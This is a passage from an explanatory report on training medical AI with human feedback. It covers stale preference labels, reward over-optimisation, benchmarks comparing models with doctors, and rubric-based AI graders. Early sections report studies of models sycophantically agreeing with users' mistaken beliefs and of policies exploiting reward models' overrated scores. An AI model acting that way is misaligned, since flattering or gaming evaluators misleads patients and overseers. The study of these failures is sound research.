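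Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data. This preference is modest, but it is stronger than the 55% in the example above and could have a large effect after training. Much of the preference was harmless, however, because it came from cases where the user was right. It also varied with the evaluators and their instructions. On mistaken moral or personal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's evaluators slightly disfavoured it.

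Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models directly and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A medical chatbot that remembers a patient's history and opinions might therefore be more likely to agree with a mistaken belief, even if its training has not changed.

Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, a result that *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites in a review of the evidence on sycophancy. That was the highest rate among the models they tested, and developers have since replaced most models of that period.

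### Over-optimisation

Training can make answers worse even when evaluators have no shared bias. A reward model estimates quality from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are too high by chance. Optimising the policy harder for high scores makes it produce more of these overrated answers. At some point, its scores keep rising while the real quality of its answers falls, a problem called reward over-optimisation.

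Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation without human evaluators, because they would have needed too many labels. Instead, they used one reward model, which they called the gold standard, to supply the labels. They trained other reward models on those labels, optimised against them, and used the gold standard to check whether the answers had improved. The gold-standard score at first rose roughly with the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, then fell once the divergence passed a certain point.

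Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how that distance depends on the number of labels. In their simplified model, the greatest possible improvement is approximately

σ √(2 min{K, log(pM)})

Here σ is the spread in true quality among possible answers, K is the permitted divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds log(pM), further divergence brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of three sizes.

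Because of the logarithm, the maximum improvement grows slowly as comparisons are added, which is a problem for fields with expensive evaluators. ClinAlign's doctors labelled 7,034 pairs. Even if every comparison were relevant to every question (p = 1), ten times as many would raise the maximum improvement by only about 12%. At $75 a pair, the extra labels would cost nearly $5 million.

Both experiments used the gold standard to label the data and to judge the results, so the labels contained no systematic error. Collecting more such labels slowly reduces over-optimisation, but when evaluators share a misconception, more labels only make the reward model reproduce it more exactly. Over-optimisation is also easier for people to catch because it tends to end in odd text, whereas an answer that exploits a doctor's mistaken belief looks correct to any doctor who shares that belief.

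A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model helps with both problems. With β = 1 instead of 0.1, evaluators' 55% preference for the answer promising a cure would move even odds only to 1.2 to 1. But the penalty also limits improvement on the questions that evaluators judge well, and the laboratory usually can't tell which those are.

### Whether doctors can still judge the best models

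In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks of the kind that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, covering advice on patient care, documentation and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and three or more physicians agreed on the grading criteria for each (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). As a baseline, other physicians answered every task within their own specialty, with web access and no time limit.

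The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the doctors scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot with a medical search function, and 48.1 outside it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. So most of GPT-5.4's lead over the doctors came from the clinical version of the product, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about matched them.

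The test favoured the models in some ways, since OpenAI built it around conversations with its own product and GPT-5.4 did the grading. But cases that were difficult for OpenAI's models were about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool, and in about a third of the tasks physicians were trying to expose weaknesses, so the models would probably do better on ordinary cases. Answer length is unlikely to explain their lead, because the scoring adjusts for it. *InclusionMed* (2026) used the same adjustment when it included the benchmark in a wider set of medical tests in November.

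The scores date from April, and models have improved since. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* puts the newer GPT-5.5 Instant close to the company's leading models on health questions. The best systems probably now write better answers to such tasks than most specialists.

Specialists may still be able to judge these answers, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. HealthBench Professional depends on this. If physicians did not know what a good answer should contain, their criteria and the resulting score of 59.0 would be meaningless. A doctor may also leave a point out of a written answer because it takes time to explain or seems too obvious, then give credit for it when someone else includes it.

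But the criteria came from groups of physicians who revised them over three phases, while a preference label may come from one doctor in a few minutes. That doctor is more like the specialists who wrote the baseline answers and earned less than half of the available points. If those specialists left something out because they didn't think of it, they may also miss it as evaluators. We can't tell from the scores how often each explanation applies. A better test would be to have the same specialists choose between pairs of answers without seeing the criteria, then compare their choices with the panel's grades.

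OpenAI also reports that doctors tested ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations before its launch and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts an error that the doctor missed as a success, and trials have shown that doctors sometimes accept wrong advice from AI. A smaller comparison is more informative because it used 355 tasks for which three doctors had independently named the correct sources. ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human doctors did.

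### Where judging is easier than answering

How far the premise behind scalable oversight, that judging is easier than answering, holds in medicine depends on the kind of error.

An answer is easier to judge when it contains everything the evaluator needs to check it. If a reply gives a child's dose in milligrams, a doctor can recalculate it from the child's weight in less than a minute. A doctor can also see at once that a plan includes penicillin for a patient whose notes record an allergy to it. However, an easy check catches only the errors it covers. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run any program they liked, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF because their tests were too simple.

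To catch an invented citation, an evaluator needs a search engine more than medical knowledge. Anyone can usually find out in a minute or two of searching whether a paper exists. An evaluator who can't search can judge only whether the reference looks plausible, and language models are good at producing plausible references. Real papers that don't support the claim are harder to catch, because someone has to read them. At ten minutes each, checking five references would take a doctor 50 minutes, which costs $125 at $150 an hour.

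The advantage disappears when the answers omit something. Constipation is a treatable condition that can contribute to repeated urinary infections in children, but neither answer A nor answer B mentions it. A doctor evaluating the answers can question a wrong statement on the page, but to notice this omission, they have to consider the possible causes as if no one had answered yet.

Comparing answers can help here, since a doctor who would not have thought of constipation may see its importance when one reply mentions it. But if the policy mentions constipation in only 5% of its replies, both replies to a question will omit it about 90% of the time (0.95²). In those pairs, even an evaluator who notices the omission cannot record it by choosing one reply over the other.

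## When medical knowledge changes after labelling

Answers A and B to the parent's question about preventive antibiotics match two editions of a review by Cochrane, an international organisation that gathers and assesses medical trials. Answer B matches the 2011 edition, which concluded that large, well-designed trials were still needed to tell whether the drugs work. Answer A matches the 2019 edition, which concluded that long-term antibiotics may lower the risk of another infection, but that the benefit may be small and must be weighed against antibiotic resistance. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses the two editions as its example of a medical answer that changed.

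A doctor who compared the answers in 2015 would have been right to prefer B. The record of that choice hasn't changed, but B is now the wrong answer. Because the doctor made no mistake, neither better evaluators nor a larger panel would have prevented the problem.

### How fast medical advice changes

Vladika and colleagues built a dataset, MedRevQA, from the abstracts of 16,501 Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. A language model turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane never updated 12,122 of the reviews. The other 4,379 are successive editions covering 1,535 questions, and the verdict changed on 512 of them (33%). Two annotators checked the verdicts on these 512 questions by hand, which form a smaller dataset, MedChangeQA.

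However, 512 is only 3.7% of all 13,657 distinct questions. This low figure includes every question that Cochrane never revisited as unchanged, although some of those answers may be out of date. The high figure covers only questions that reviewers thought worth revisiting, often because new trials had appeared. These questions also have 2.85 editions on average, so their answers had several chances to change. The rate for medical questions in general probably lies between the two figures.

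Most often, the answer changed from "not enough information" to a firm verdict, as it did for the antibiotics question. But some answers changed the other way, when further research undermined an earlier conclusion.

Other studies of Cochrane reviews found lower rates of changed conclusions. *Investing in updating* followed a group of reviews for four years and estimated that 9% of the updated ones changed their conclusion. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found a changed conclusion in 8 of 204 updated reviews that pooled trial results for their main outcome. Both studies cover much shorter periods than MedRevQA's 24 years, and they may also have required a bigger shift before counting a conclusion as changed.

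Clinical guidelines, which tell doctors what to do, are closer to what an evaluator has in mind when judging an answer. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014) reports on 619 recommendations of the strongest class from heart guidelines published between 1998 and 2007. The next edition kept 80.0% of them, downgraded or reversed 9.2% and omitted 10.8%. An omitted recommendation is not necessarily wrong, so the share that would mislead an evaluator lies between 9% and 20%.

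García, Sanabria and colleagues (2014) estimated how long recommendations in Spanish national guidelines stay valid. They found that 85.7% were still valid after two years, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four, a loss of 6% to 7% a year.

Knowledge about new diseases changes much faster. *Lifespan of COVID-19 living guideline recommendations* covers 1,182 recommendations from 26 continually revised guidelines. Half of the recommendations about treatments and other interventions lasted less than 354 days.

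Some changes overturn standard practice. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) looked for trials showing that an established practice was no better than doing less or than an older alternative. It found 396 such reversals among 3,017 randomised trials (13%), but 1,373 of those trials tested new treatments, which had no established use to overturn. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the rate was 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found a lower rate in leading cancer journals, where 64 of 495 trials of established practices (13%) were reversals. Researchers tend to test practices that someone already doubts, so neither rate can be taken as the share of ordinary medicine that is wrong.

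One reversal concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots were about as common with the stockings (10%) as without them (10.5%), and adverse events were more common (5% against 1%). The stockings had never worked as doctors believed, so a label that favoured them was right only by the evidence available before the trial. Training a model on that label after the trial would teach it incorrect advice.

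### The arithmetic of stale labels

Suppose that 5% of the facts behind a set of labels change each year, a little less than the rate for Spanish guidelines. The share of labels still correct after t years is 0.95 to the power t, so after five years

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226

and about 23% are stale. In a set the size of ClinAlign's 7,034 pairs, that is roughly 1,590 labels. At the pace of the COVID-19 treatment advice, 97% would be stale.

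The calculation assumes that every label depends on a fact that could change. Many labels instead reflect that one answer was clearer than the other or asked for missing details. If only half the pairs depend on changeable facts, the stale share after five years falls to about 11%. The calculation also assumes a steady rate of change. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* describes a study of 17 whole guidelines in which 90% were still valid after 3.6 years but only half after 5.8, so a dataset can look sound for several years and then deteriorate quickly.

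Replacing a stale label costs much less than finding it. At the earlier price of $75 a pair, new labels for the 1,590 stale pairs would cost about $119,000. But the laboratory doesn't know which pairs are stale, and if it re-examines the whole set, it spends roughly $330 for each stale label it finds. After one year, when 5% are stale, that figure is $1,500. Frequent checks keep the data fresher, but most of the money then goes on confirming labels that are still right.

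Guideline writers face the same problem. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* (Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues, 2015) compared ways of searching for research published since four Spanish guidelines came out. An exhaustive search took 279 hours and returned 39,136 references. In a sample of 113 recommendations, it identified 25 that might need an update. A narrower search took 174 hours, returned about a third as many references and identified 22 of the 25. A search of a curated database took 28 hours but identified only 10.

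These researchers started from written recommendations. A laboratory that has only preference labels has a harder job, because someone must first work out which medical claim decided each choice.

### From an old label to a new policy

Suppose 100 doctors compared the two antibiotic answers in 2015, and 70 of them chose B. The reward model learns a score gap of 0.85 in B's favour, and the 2019 review does not change it. If the laboratory trains a new reward model on the same records in 2026, that model will learn the same gap.

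Adding new labels can still leave the policy favouring the outdated answer. Suppose the laboratory collects 80 more in 2020 and 70% of the doctors prefer A. The combined data hold 94 votes for B and 86 for A. Ordinary RLHF treats this change of opinion as disagreement among doctors, so the reward gap shrinks to 0.09 but still favours B. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, the policy gives the outdated answer 71% of the time, even though almost half the labels are new.

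The effect may also extend to answers that no doctor compared. If answers containing "the evidence is insufficient" won many comparisons, the reward model may score replies about other treatments higher for including the phrase. However, the language model from which the reward model was built may have been trained on the 2019 review, and what it learned from the review could outweigh a handful of old labels.

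The penalty for moving away from the starting model can't correct a reward based on outdated labels. If the starting model already prefers the outdated answer, the penalty helps preserve that preference.

### When the evaluators change

There is little direct evidence about how preference labels age. The closest study tracked lay people's moral choices over a period of days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

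People changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also trained models on each participant's choices. One model, based on the Bradley-Terry formula, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the participants whose answers were least stable than for those whose answers were most stable. For the least stable group, errors also became more frequent as time passed after training, and the increase was clear in three of four tests.

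No medical fact changed during those two weeks, so the instability came from the participants. Some may have thought harder about the question, and others may have grown tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that developers can't distinguish these causes using only a record of choices, and that they also need people's reasons.

The same difficulty would affect attempts to detect stale labels by asking doctors to judge old pairs again. Suppose new evidence has overturned 5% of the labels in the past year, and doctors also reverse 10% of their choices for no medical reason. About 14% of the labels would then come back different, and new evidence would explain only about a third of those changes. Asking doctors to name the trial or guideline behind each changed answer would separate most of the real updates from the random reversals.

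### What models know about changed guidance

There is far more research on whether models know current medicine. A model that does could help find stale labels or take over part of the doctors' work.

Vladika and colleagues put the 512 changed questions to eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025, without supplying any documents. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time, but random guessing among the three possible verdicts would give it a third of the time. The models' scores on the latest verdicts were also close to chance. The result is better evidence of how hard the questions were than of how strongly the models favoured outdated verdicts.

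Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer a better test in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They matched successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, extracted the differences and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions, called TempoMed-Bench. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong options and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and either of the wrong options 2.9%. So when GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it was usually one that used to be right. A doctor may well find such an answer familiar and accept it.

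Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that models learn older guidance more thoroughly because more documents repeat it. Vladika and colleagues found support for this in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, where the titles of older Cochrane reviews appear more often than those of recent ones. A model trained on recent data can therefore still favour old advice.

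Models are much worse at recalling past guidance than current guidance. When the question named an earlier edition, their accuracy was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. Guan and colleagues also asked five models, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in fewer than 4% of cases, and three of the models never did. An automated audit that relied on a model's memory could not reliably distinguish outdated labels from those that were wrong when the doctor gave them.

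### Putting the new guideline in front of the model

An obvious solution is to give the model the current guideline instead of relying on its memory. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Its benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revisions to guideline recommendations, such as a new dose, a lower treatment threshold or a narrower group of eligible patients. In the main test, 14 models received the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and had to write the recommendation that should now apply.

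GPT-5 graded each response on whether it reflected the revision at all, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it incorporated the revision in full.

| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
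| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, detected almost every revision, but in more than a fifth of cases it failed to apply the revision fully. Some of these failures were harmless omissions. More worryingly, 8.4% of its recommendations were clinically wrong even though the prompt contained the correct guidance. Larger models did better overall, but within each model family the gap between detecting revisions and fully applying them hardly narrowed with size.

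Zeng and colleagues examined the errors of Qwen3-4B, a small model, in more detail. It did worst when one recommendation replaced another outright, recognising 94.5% of these revisions but fully incorporating only 41.1%. Instructing the model to put the updated evidence first reduced the share of responses that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and slightly increased the share that were clinically correct. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

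All these results come from prompts that included both the old recommendation and the new evidence. The new guidance was never tested alone, so the old text may have caused some of the errors. GPT-5 extracted the revisions from the guidelines, verified them and then graded the responses, which could have introduced errors that the later steps would miss. As a check, two clinicians judged 300 of Qwen3-4B's responses and found an even larger gap, with 92.3% of the responses recognising the revision and 52.0% fully incorporating it. Of the 144 incomplete responses, they considered 61 clinically incorrect.

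That check is also the best evidence here about AI graders. GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians on full incorporation 85.3% of the time but was more lenient, passing 57.3% of the responses compared with their 52.0%. These figures imply that GPT-5 accepted about 30 of the 144 responses the clinicians had judged incomplete, or one in five, and rejected about 14 that they had accepted.

An AI grader with the current guideline in its prompt would therefore catch most outdated answers, but it would tend to pass those that mention the change and omit one of its conditions, and training would then reward them. In the antibiotics case, a reply might report the possible benefit from the 2019 review and leave out the warning about resistance. The exact error rates may not carry over, because judging a recommendation differs from writing one and newer models may do both better. Still, a laboratory that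 uses such a grader should have doctors check a sample of the answers the grader accepts, paying particular attention to who is eligible and how strong the recommendation is.

### Keeping the training signal current

#### Retrieval

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes changing a model's weights as the slowest form of feedback, compared with corrections that act while the model runs. Retrieval is one of these faster corrections. The system searches for relevant documents when a question arrives, so a new guideline can affect answers as soon as it is indexed.

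Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two different sets of search tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidance from 79.7% to 85.3%, and the other lowered it to 76.6%. In one wrong answer they examined, GPT-5 had found the right guideline but also several web pages, some of which may have conflicted with it.

Retrieval also doesn't change the reward model. If old labels trained the reward model to prefer B, a policy that finds the 2019 review and reports it faithfully will receive a lower reward during training. Giving the retrieved documents to the reward model and the evaluators too would help with new comparisons, but the old labels would stay in the data.

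#### Giving old labels less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimization to preferences that drift. They add a date to the score, so that r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, t), and multiply each label's contribution to the training loss by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time of the label, T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 the method treats all labels alike. They call it non-stationary DPO.

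For the antibiotics labels, with time measured in years, T = 2021 and γ = 0.8, the labels from 2020 keep their full weight and those from 2015 count for 0.8⁵, or 0.33, each. The weighted vote is now 58% for A, and with β = 0.1 the policy gives the up-to-date answer 97% of the time, up from 29%.

The method works here because the question has new labels. If doctors never labelled the pair again, the method would scale down all its labels by the same factor, and they would still favour B. The theory behind non-stationary DPO similarly assumes a minimum number of labels from every period. Its guarantee is also weaker than that of standard methods, which assume fixed preferences. The bound on lost reward falls with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for standard methods.

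Son and colleagues tested the idea on simulated, non-medical changes. In one experiment, they labelled older data with one public reward model and newer data with another, then trained a version of Llama 2. Non-stationary DPO predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO when nearly all the labels had flipped and the change was recent. When 70% or fewer had flipped, the two methods did about equally well. Adding the date to the prompt made little difference.

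Medicine looks unlike the conditions in which the method did best. With 5% of labels going out of date each year, most stay valid for a long time, and the changes are scattered across topics. Discounting by age alone would cut the weight of a five-year-old label to a third, although 77% of such labels are still right and each took a doctor's time to produce. A discount that varied by topic, steep for COVID-19 treatment and shallow for anatomy, would waste less of that work.

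#### Training on contrasts

Another approach is to teach the model the specific points where it is out of date. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, started from current American cancer guidelines and asked Qwen3-4B whether each recommendation was correct. When the model answered that one was incorrect, they recorded the answer it gave instead and an explanation of the difference. They then turned these contrasts into training questions in four formats. The most effective format presents several similar patients with one shared list of options, so the model has to match each patient to the right current recommendation.

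Training in this format raised accuracy on 1,992 cancer-staging cases from 57.6% to 64.8% and the HealthBench Professional score slightly, from 0.247 to 0.263. Two retrieval methods raised staging accuracy to about 60% but lowered the HealthBench Professional score to below 0.2. A method that edits the model's knowledge directly raised staging accuracy almost as much as the training did, to 63.8%, but lowered the HealthBench Professional score to 0.099. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 67.3% on staging without special training, so the gain may be smaller for a large model.

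These contrasts pair the guideline with the model's own wrong answer, which may never have been official advice. They train the model on correct answers, without preference labels. A laboratory could turn them into preference labels by marking the current recommendation as the preferred answer, but Huang and colleagues did not try this.

Their results include scores on MedGUIDE, an older test whose section on the most common type of lung cancer now has a largely outdated answer key. After the update, the model's score on that section fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, while its score on staging cases for the same cancer, with a current answer key, rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. A developer who looked only at the old test would have concluded that the training had made the model worse. A reward model built on old labels similarly marks down current answers during training, where no one sees a score drop.

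#### Scheduled relabelling

The most direct remedy is to collect the labels again. Martínez García and colleagues note that guideline writers are usually advised to revise their work every two to three years, and García and colleagues consider more than three years potentially too long. Relabelling a set the size of ClinAlign's every three years would cost about $176,000 a year at $75 a pair. If 5% of the labels went out of date each year, about 14% would be stale just before each round. A large laboratory could afford this, but most of the doctors' hours would go to questions whose answers had not changed, and the schedule is far too slow for a new disease.

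Relabelling when the evidence changes would be a better use of their time. The narrower literature search that caught 22 of 25 outdated recommendations suggests that monitoring need not be exhaustive. Software might further reduce the amount of checking. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity to flag facts that had changed since the models' training data ended. With checking limited to 20% of the queries, the classifier caught 63% of the stale facts, compared with 45% for a method based on the model's uncertainty. But these were facts that public databases track, such as who leads a government or coaches a team, and changes in medical evidence are seldom so clear-cut.

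Event-driven relabelling requires each label to be linked to the evidence behind it. Recording the date, the topic and the guideline or review that decided the choice would add perhaps a minute to a doctor's work on each pair. With those records, the publication of Cochrane's 2019 review would have been enough to flag every label on the parent's question for rechecking.

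## Written criteria and AI graders in place of human preferences

Linking each label to its evidence makes stale labels easier to find, but doctors still have to judge every pair of answers. Developers can instead ask doctors to write down the rules behind their choices, then use an AI grader to apply them. Once a doctor has written that an answer about preventive antibiotics should mention resistance, the grader can check a million answers against that rule.

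### From a constitution to a rubric

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) was an early step in this direction. It used a short list of written principles, such as preferring the less harmful response, in two stages. First, a language model criticised its own answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten versions. Then a model compared pairs of answers against a principle, and its choices became the preference labels for harmlessness used to train a reward model. People still provided the labels for helpfulness. Training on labels from a model is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and is otherwise much like RLHF.

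A constitution applies the same principles to every question. A principle like "Prefer the less harmful response" gives a grader little help in choosing between answers A and B to the parent's question, since neither sounds harmful. A rubric instead lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a training reward:

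r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if answer y meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which covered common or dangerous errors, had a weight of 0.9 and were met if the answer avoided the error.

A simple rubric for the parent's question might look like this, with the grades for answer A (a small possible benefit, and a risk of resistance):

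| Criterion | Weight | Answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the benefit may be small | 1.0 | Met |
| Tells the parent to seek care promptly if the child has a fever | 1.0 | Not met |
| Warns about antibiotic resistance | 0.7 | Met |
| Mentions constipation as a treatable cause | 0.7 | Not met |
| Suggests that the child drink enough | 0.3 | Not met |
| Avoids promising that the drugs will stop the infections | 0.9 | Met |

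The weights add up to 4.6, so answer A scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4.6, or about 0.57. Answer B, which says only that the evidence is insufficient, avoids the pitfall but meets no other criterion, so it scores about 0.20.

Both answers lose points for omitting constipation, whereas choosing between them would not show that both had left it out. Training can also make more use of the rare answers that mention it. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and trained the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the model mentions constipation in 5% of its answers, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 will mention it (1 − 0.95¹⁶), compared with about 10% for a pair.

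Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of rubrics by training a model with 7 billion parameters on 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing it on another 1,000. With a grader that had no rubric, the model scored 23.9%. Rubrics written by physicians raised this to 34.8%, and rubrics that an AI wrote from a reference answer raised it to 35.9%. When the AI had no reference answer, the score was 32.0%, about the same as when a grader compared each answer with the reference and used no rubric (31.7%). So AI can do much of the rubric writing, but it does better with expert knowledge to draw on. Generic criteria such as "the response is concise" did worse than criteria written for each question.

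### How ClinAlign turned doctors' edits into principles

In ClinAlign, Lyu and colleagues built rubrics from their doctors' votes. They gave GPT-5.1 each question, both answers and the doctors' majority choice, and it drafted 7 to 20 criteria. One physician flagged wrong, ambiguous or missing criteria, and a second audited the changes. If the two disagreed, the rubric went through another round. About three quarters of the 7,034 rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

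Many of the doctors' edits made similar points, so the researchers condensed them into 119 principles. They sorted the criteria by how urgent the question was, how much uncertainty it involved, whether the user had medical training, and which of 21 kinds of task it called for. They then grouped similar criteria and refined the resulting principles with physicians. Under one principle, if a serious question can't be settled without an examination or test, the answer should say so, avoid a definite diagnosis and point the user to a suitable clinician or test.

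For a new question, GPT-5.1 classifies the case, looks up the matching principles (about 23 on average) and converts them into specific criteria. It wrote rubrics for 16,872 more questions this way, without a doctor reviewing each one.

Lyu and colleagues used the rubrics to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the grader. HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations. The last column comes from LLMEval-Med, a separate Chinese test.

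| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 40.6% | 39.2% |
| AI drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% | 39.2% |
| Drafts revised by doctors | 22.9% | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| From principles, same questions | 24.4% | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| From principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% | 44.7% |

With the full set of questions, a model with 30 billion parameters improved from 15.0% to 33.4% on HealthBench Hard.

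The unrevised drafts account for 16.0 of the 17.7 points that the smaller model gained from doctor-revised rubrics on HealthBench Hard. The doctors' revisions made more difference to the overall score and to medical reasoning, but the drafts did better on a test of safety and ethics, at 85.3% against 81.7%. GPT-5.1 was given the doctors' preferred answer when it wrote the drafts, and the main results include no version without that information, so they don't show that doctors were nearly unnecessary.

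The principles did about as well as the doctors' own revisions on the same questions, but they could be extended to more questions. In a separate test with a fixed amount of computation, HealthBench Hard scores rose steadily as the number of different questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000, with most of the improvement coming by 5,000.

### Vetoes and reusable checks

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a dangerous error with good points elsewhere. In ProMedical, Geng and colleagues therefore treat safety as a veto. Their reward is

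clip(S₁ + αS₂, 0, 1 + β) − λS₃

S₁ is the weighted score on ordinary criteria, from 0 to 1. S₂ counts extra merits such as empathy, and α sets their value. S₃ counts safety violations. The clip function limits the positive part to between 0 and 1 + β, and the penalty λ is at least 1 + β. With β = 0.2 and λ = 1.2, the best possible answer with one violation scores 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, no more than a harmless answer that meets none of the criteria.

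Gemini 3 Pro wrote ProMedical's rubrics. Medical professionals corrected them in batches of 500, and the corrected rubrics served as examples for the next batch. By the end, 96.4% passed the experts' review. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the resulting data ranked 86.6% of test pairs correctly, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5.

Geng and colleagues also report that a policy trained with this reward model improved by 22.3% in accuracy and 21.7% in safety. Those figures almost exactly match the differences between the reward model and the untrained Qwen3-8B when judging answers (22.25 and 21.75 points), so they may measure the reward model's improvement as a judge rather than any improvement in the policy's answers.

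Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google built RubricsTree, a permanent library of checks for a health assistant that uses data from wearable sensors. A physician-led panel reviewed 4,000 user questions and developed more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, arranged as a tree from broad abilities down to single checks. An AI router selects the relevant branches for each question. Each branch divides its weight equally among the items directly below it, so if the tree has four main branches and one of them contains five checks, each of those checks counts for 1/4 × 1/5, or 5%, of the full tree.

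Agreement between RubricsTree and a separate panel of six experts had a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an older system that graded answers against general principles. When the researchers gave the assistant false health readings, RubricsTree gave a lower score in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of question, while the older system did so in 49% to 58%. Training with RubricsTree as the reward raised the test scores of three small Qwen models to 40% to 67% above their starting levels.

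However, only one of the six experts was an experienced physician, and the router may skip a check that is rarely needed but critical. Zhang and colleagues also expect that other populations, languages and care settings would need further rounds of expert work.

Gunjal and colleagues found that generic criteria worked poorly, but RubricsTree and ClinAlign both reuse rules successfully, probably because they fit the rules to the question. RubricsTree does this by selecting checks, and ClinAlign by rewriting principles as specific criteria.

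### How far AI graders can be trusted

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI grader with physicians on 29,511 judgements about whether a HealthBench answer met a criterion. Two to five physicians had labelled each case. The grader, Google's Gemma 4 31B, agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another, with a macro-F1 of 0.698 against their labels compared with 0.672 between physicians.

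This makes the grader a reasonable substitute for one more doctor, but it doesn't show that its grades are correct. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that all doctors share a false belief on 10% of questions, and that each is independently right eight times out of nine on the rest. Two doctors will agree 82% of the time. A grader that is always right will agree with a doctor less often, 80% of the time, because it contradicts every doctor on the questions they all get wrong. A grader that always gives the doctors' usual answer, including their false beliefs, will agree with a doctor 90% of the time, which is more often than another doctor would.

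Scores also depend heavily on the choice of grader. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two models grade the same set of answers to HealthBench Hard, Gemma 4 31B gave them 34.4% and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave them 50.2%. That 15.8-point difference is nearly as large as the improvement from ClinAlign's doctor-revised rubrics. Scores from different graders therefore can't be compared with each other, though comparisons made with a single grader can still be informative.

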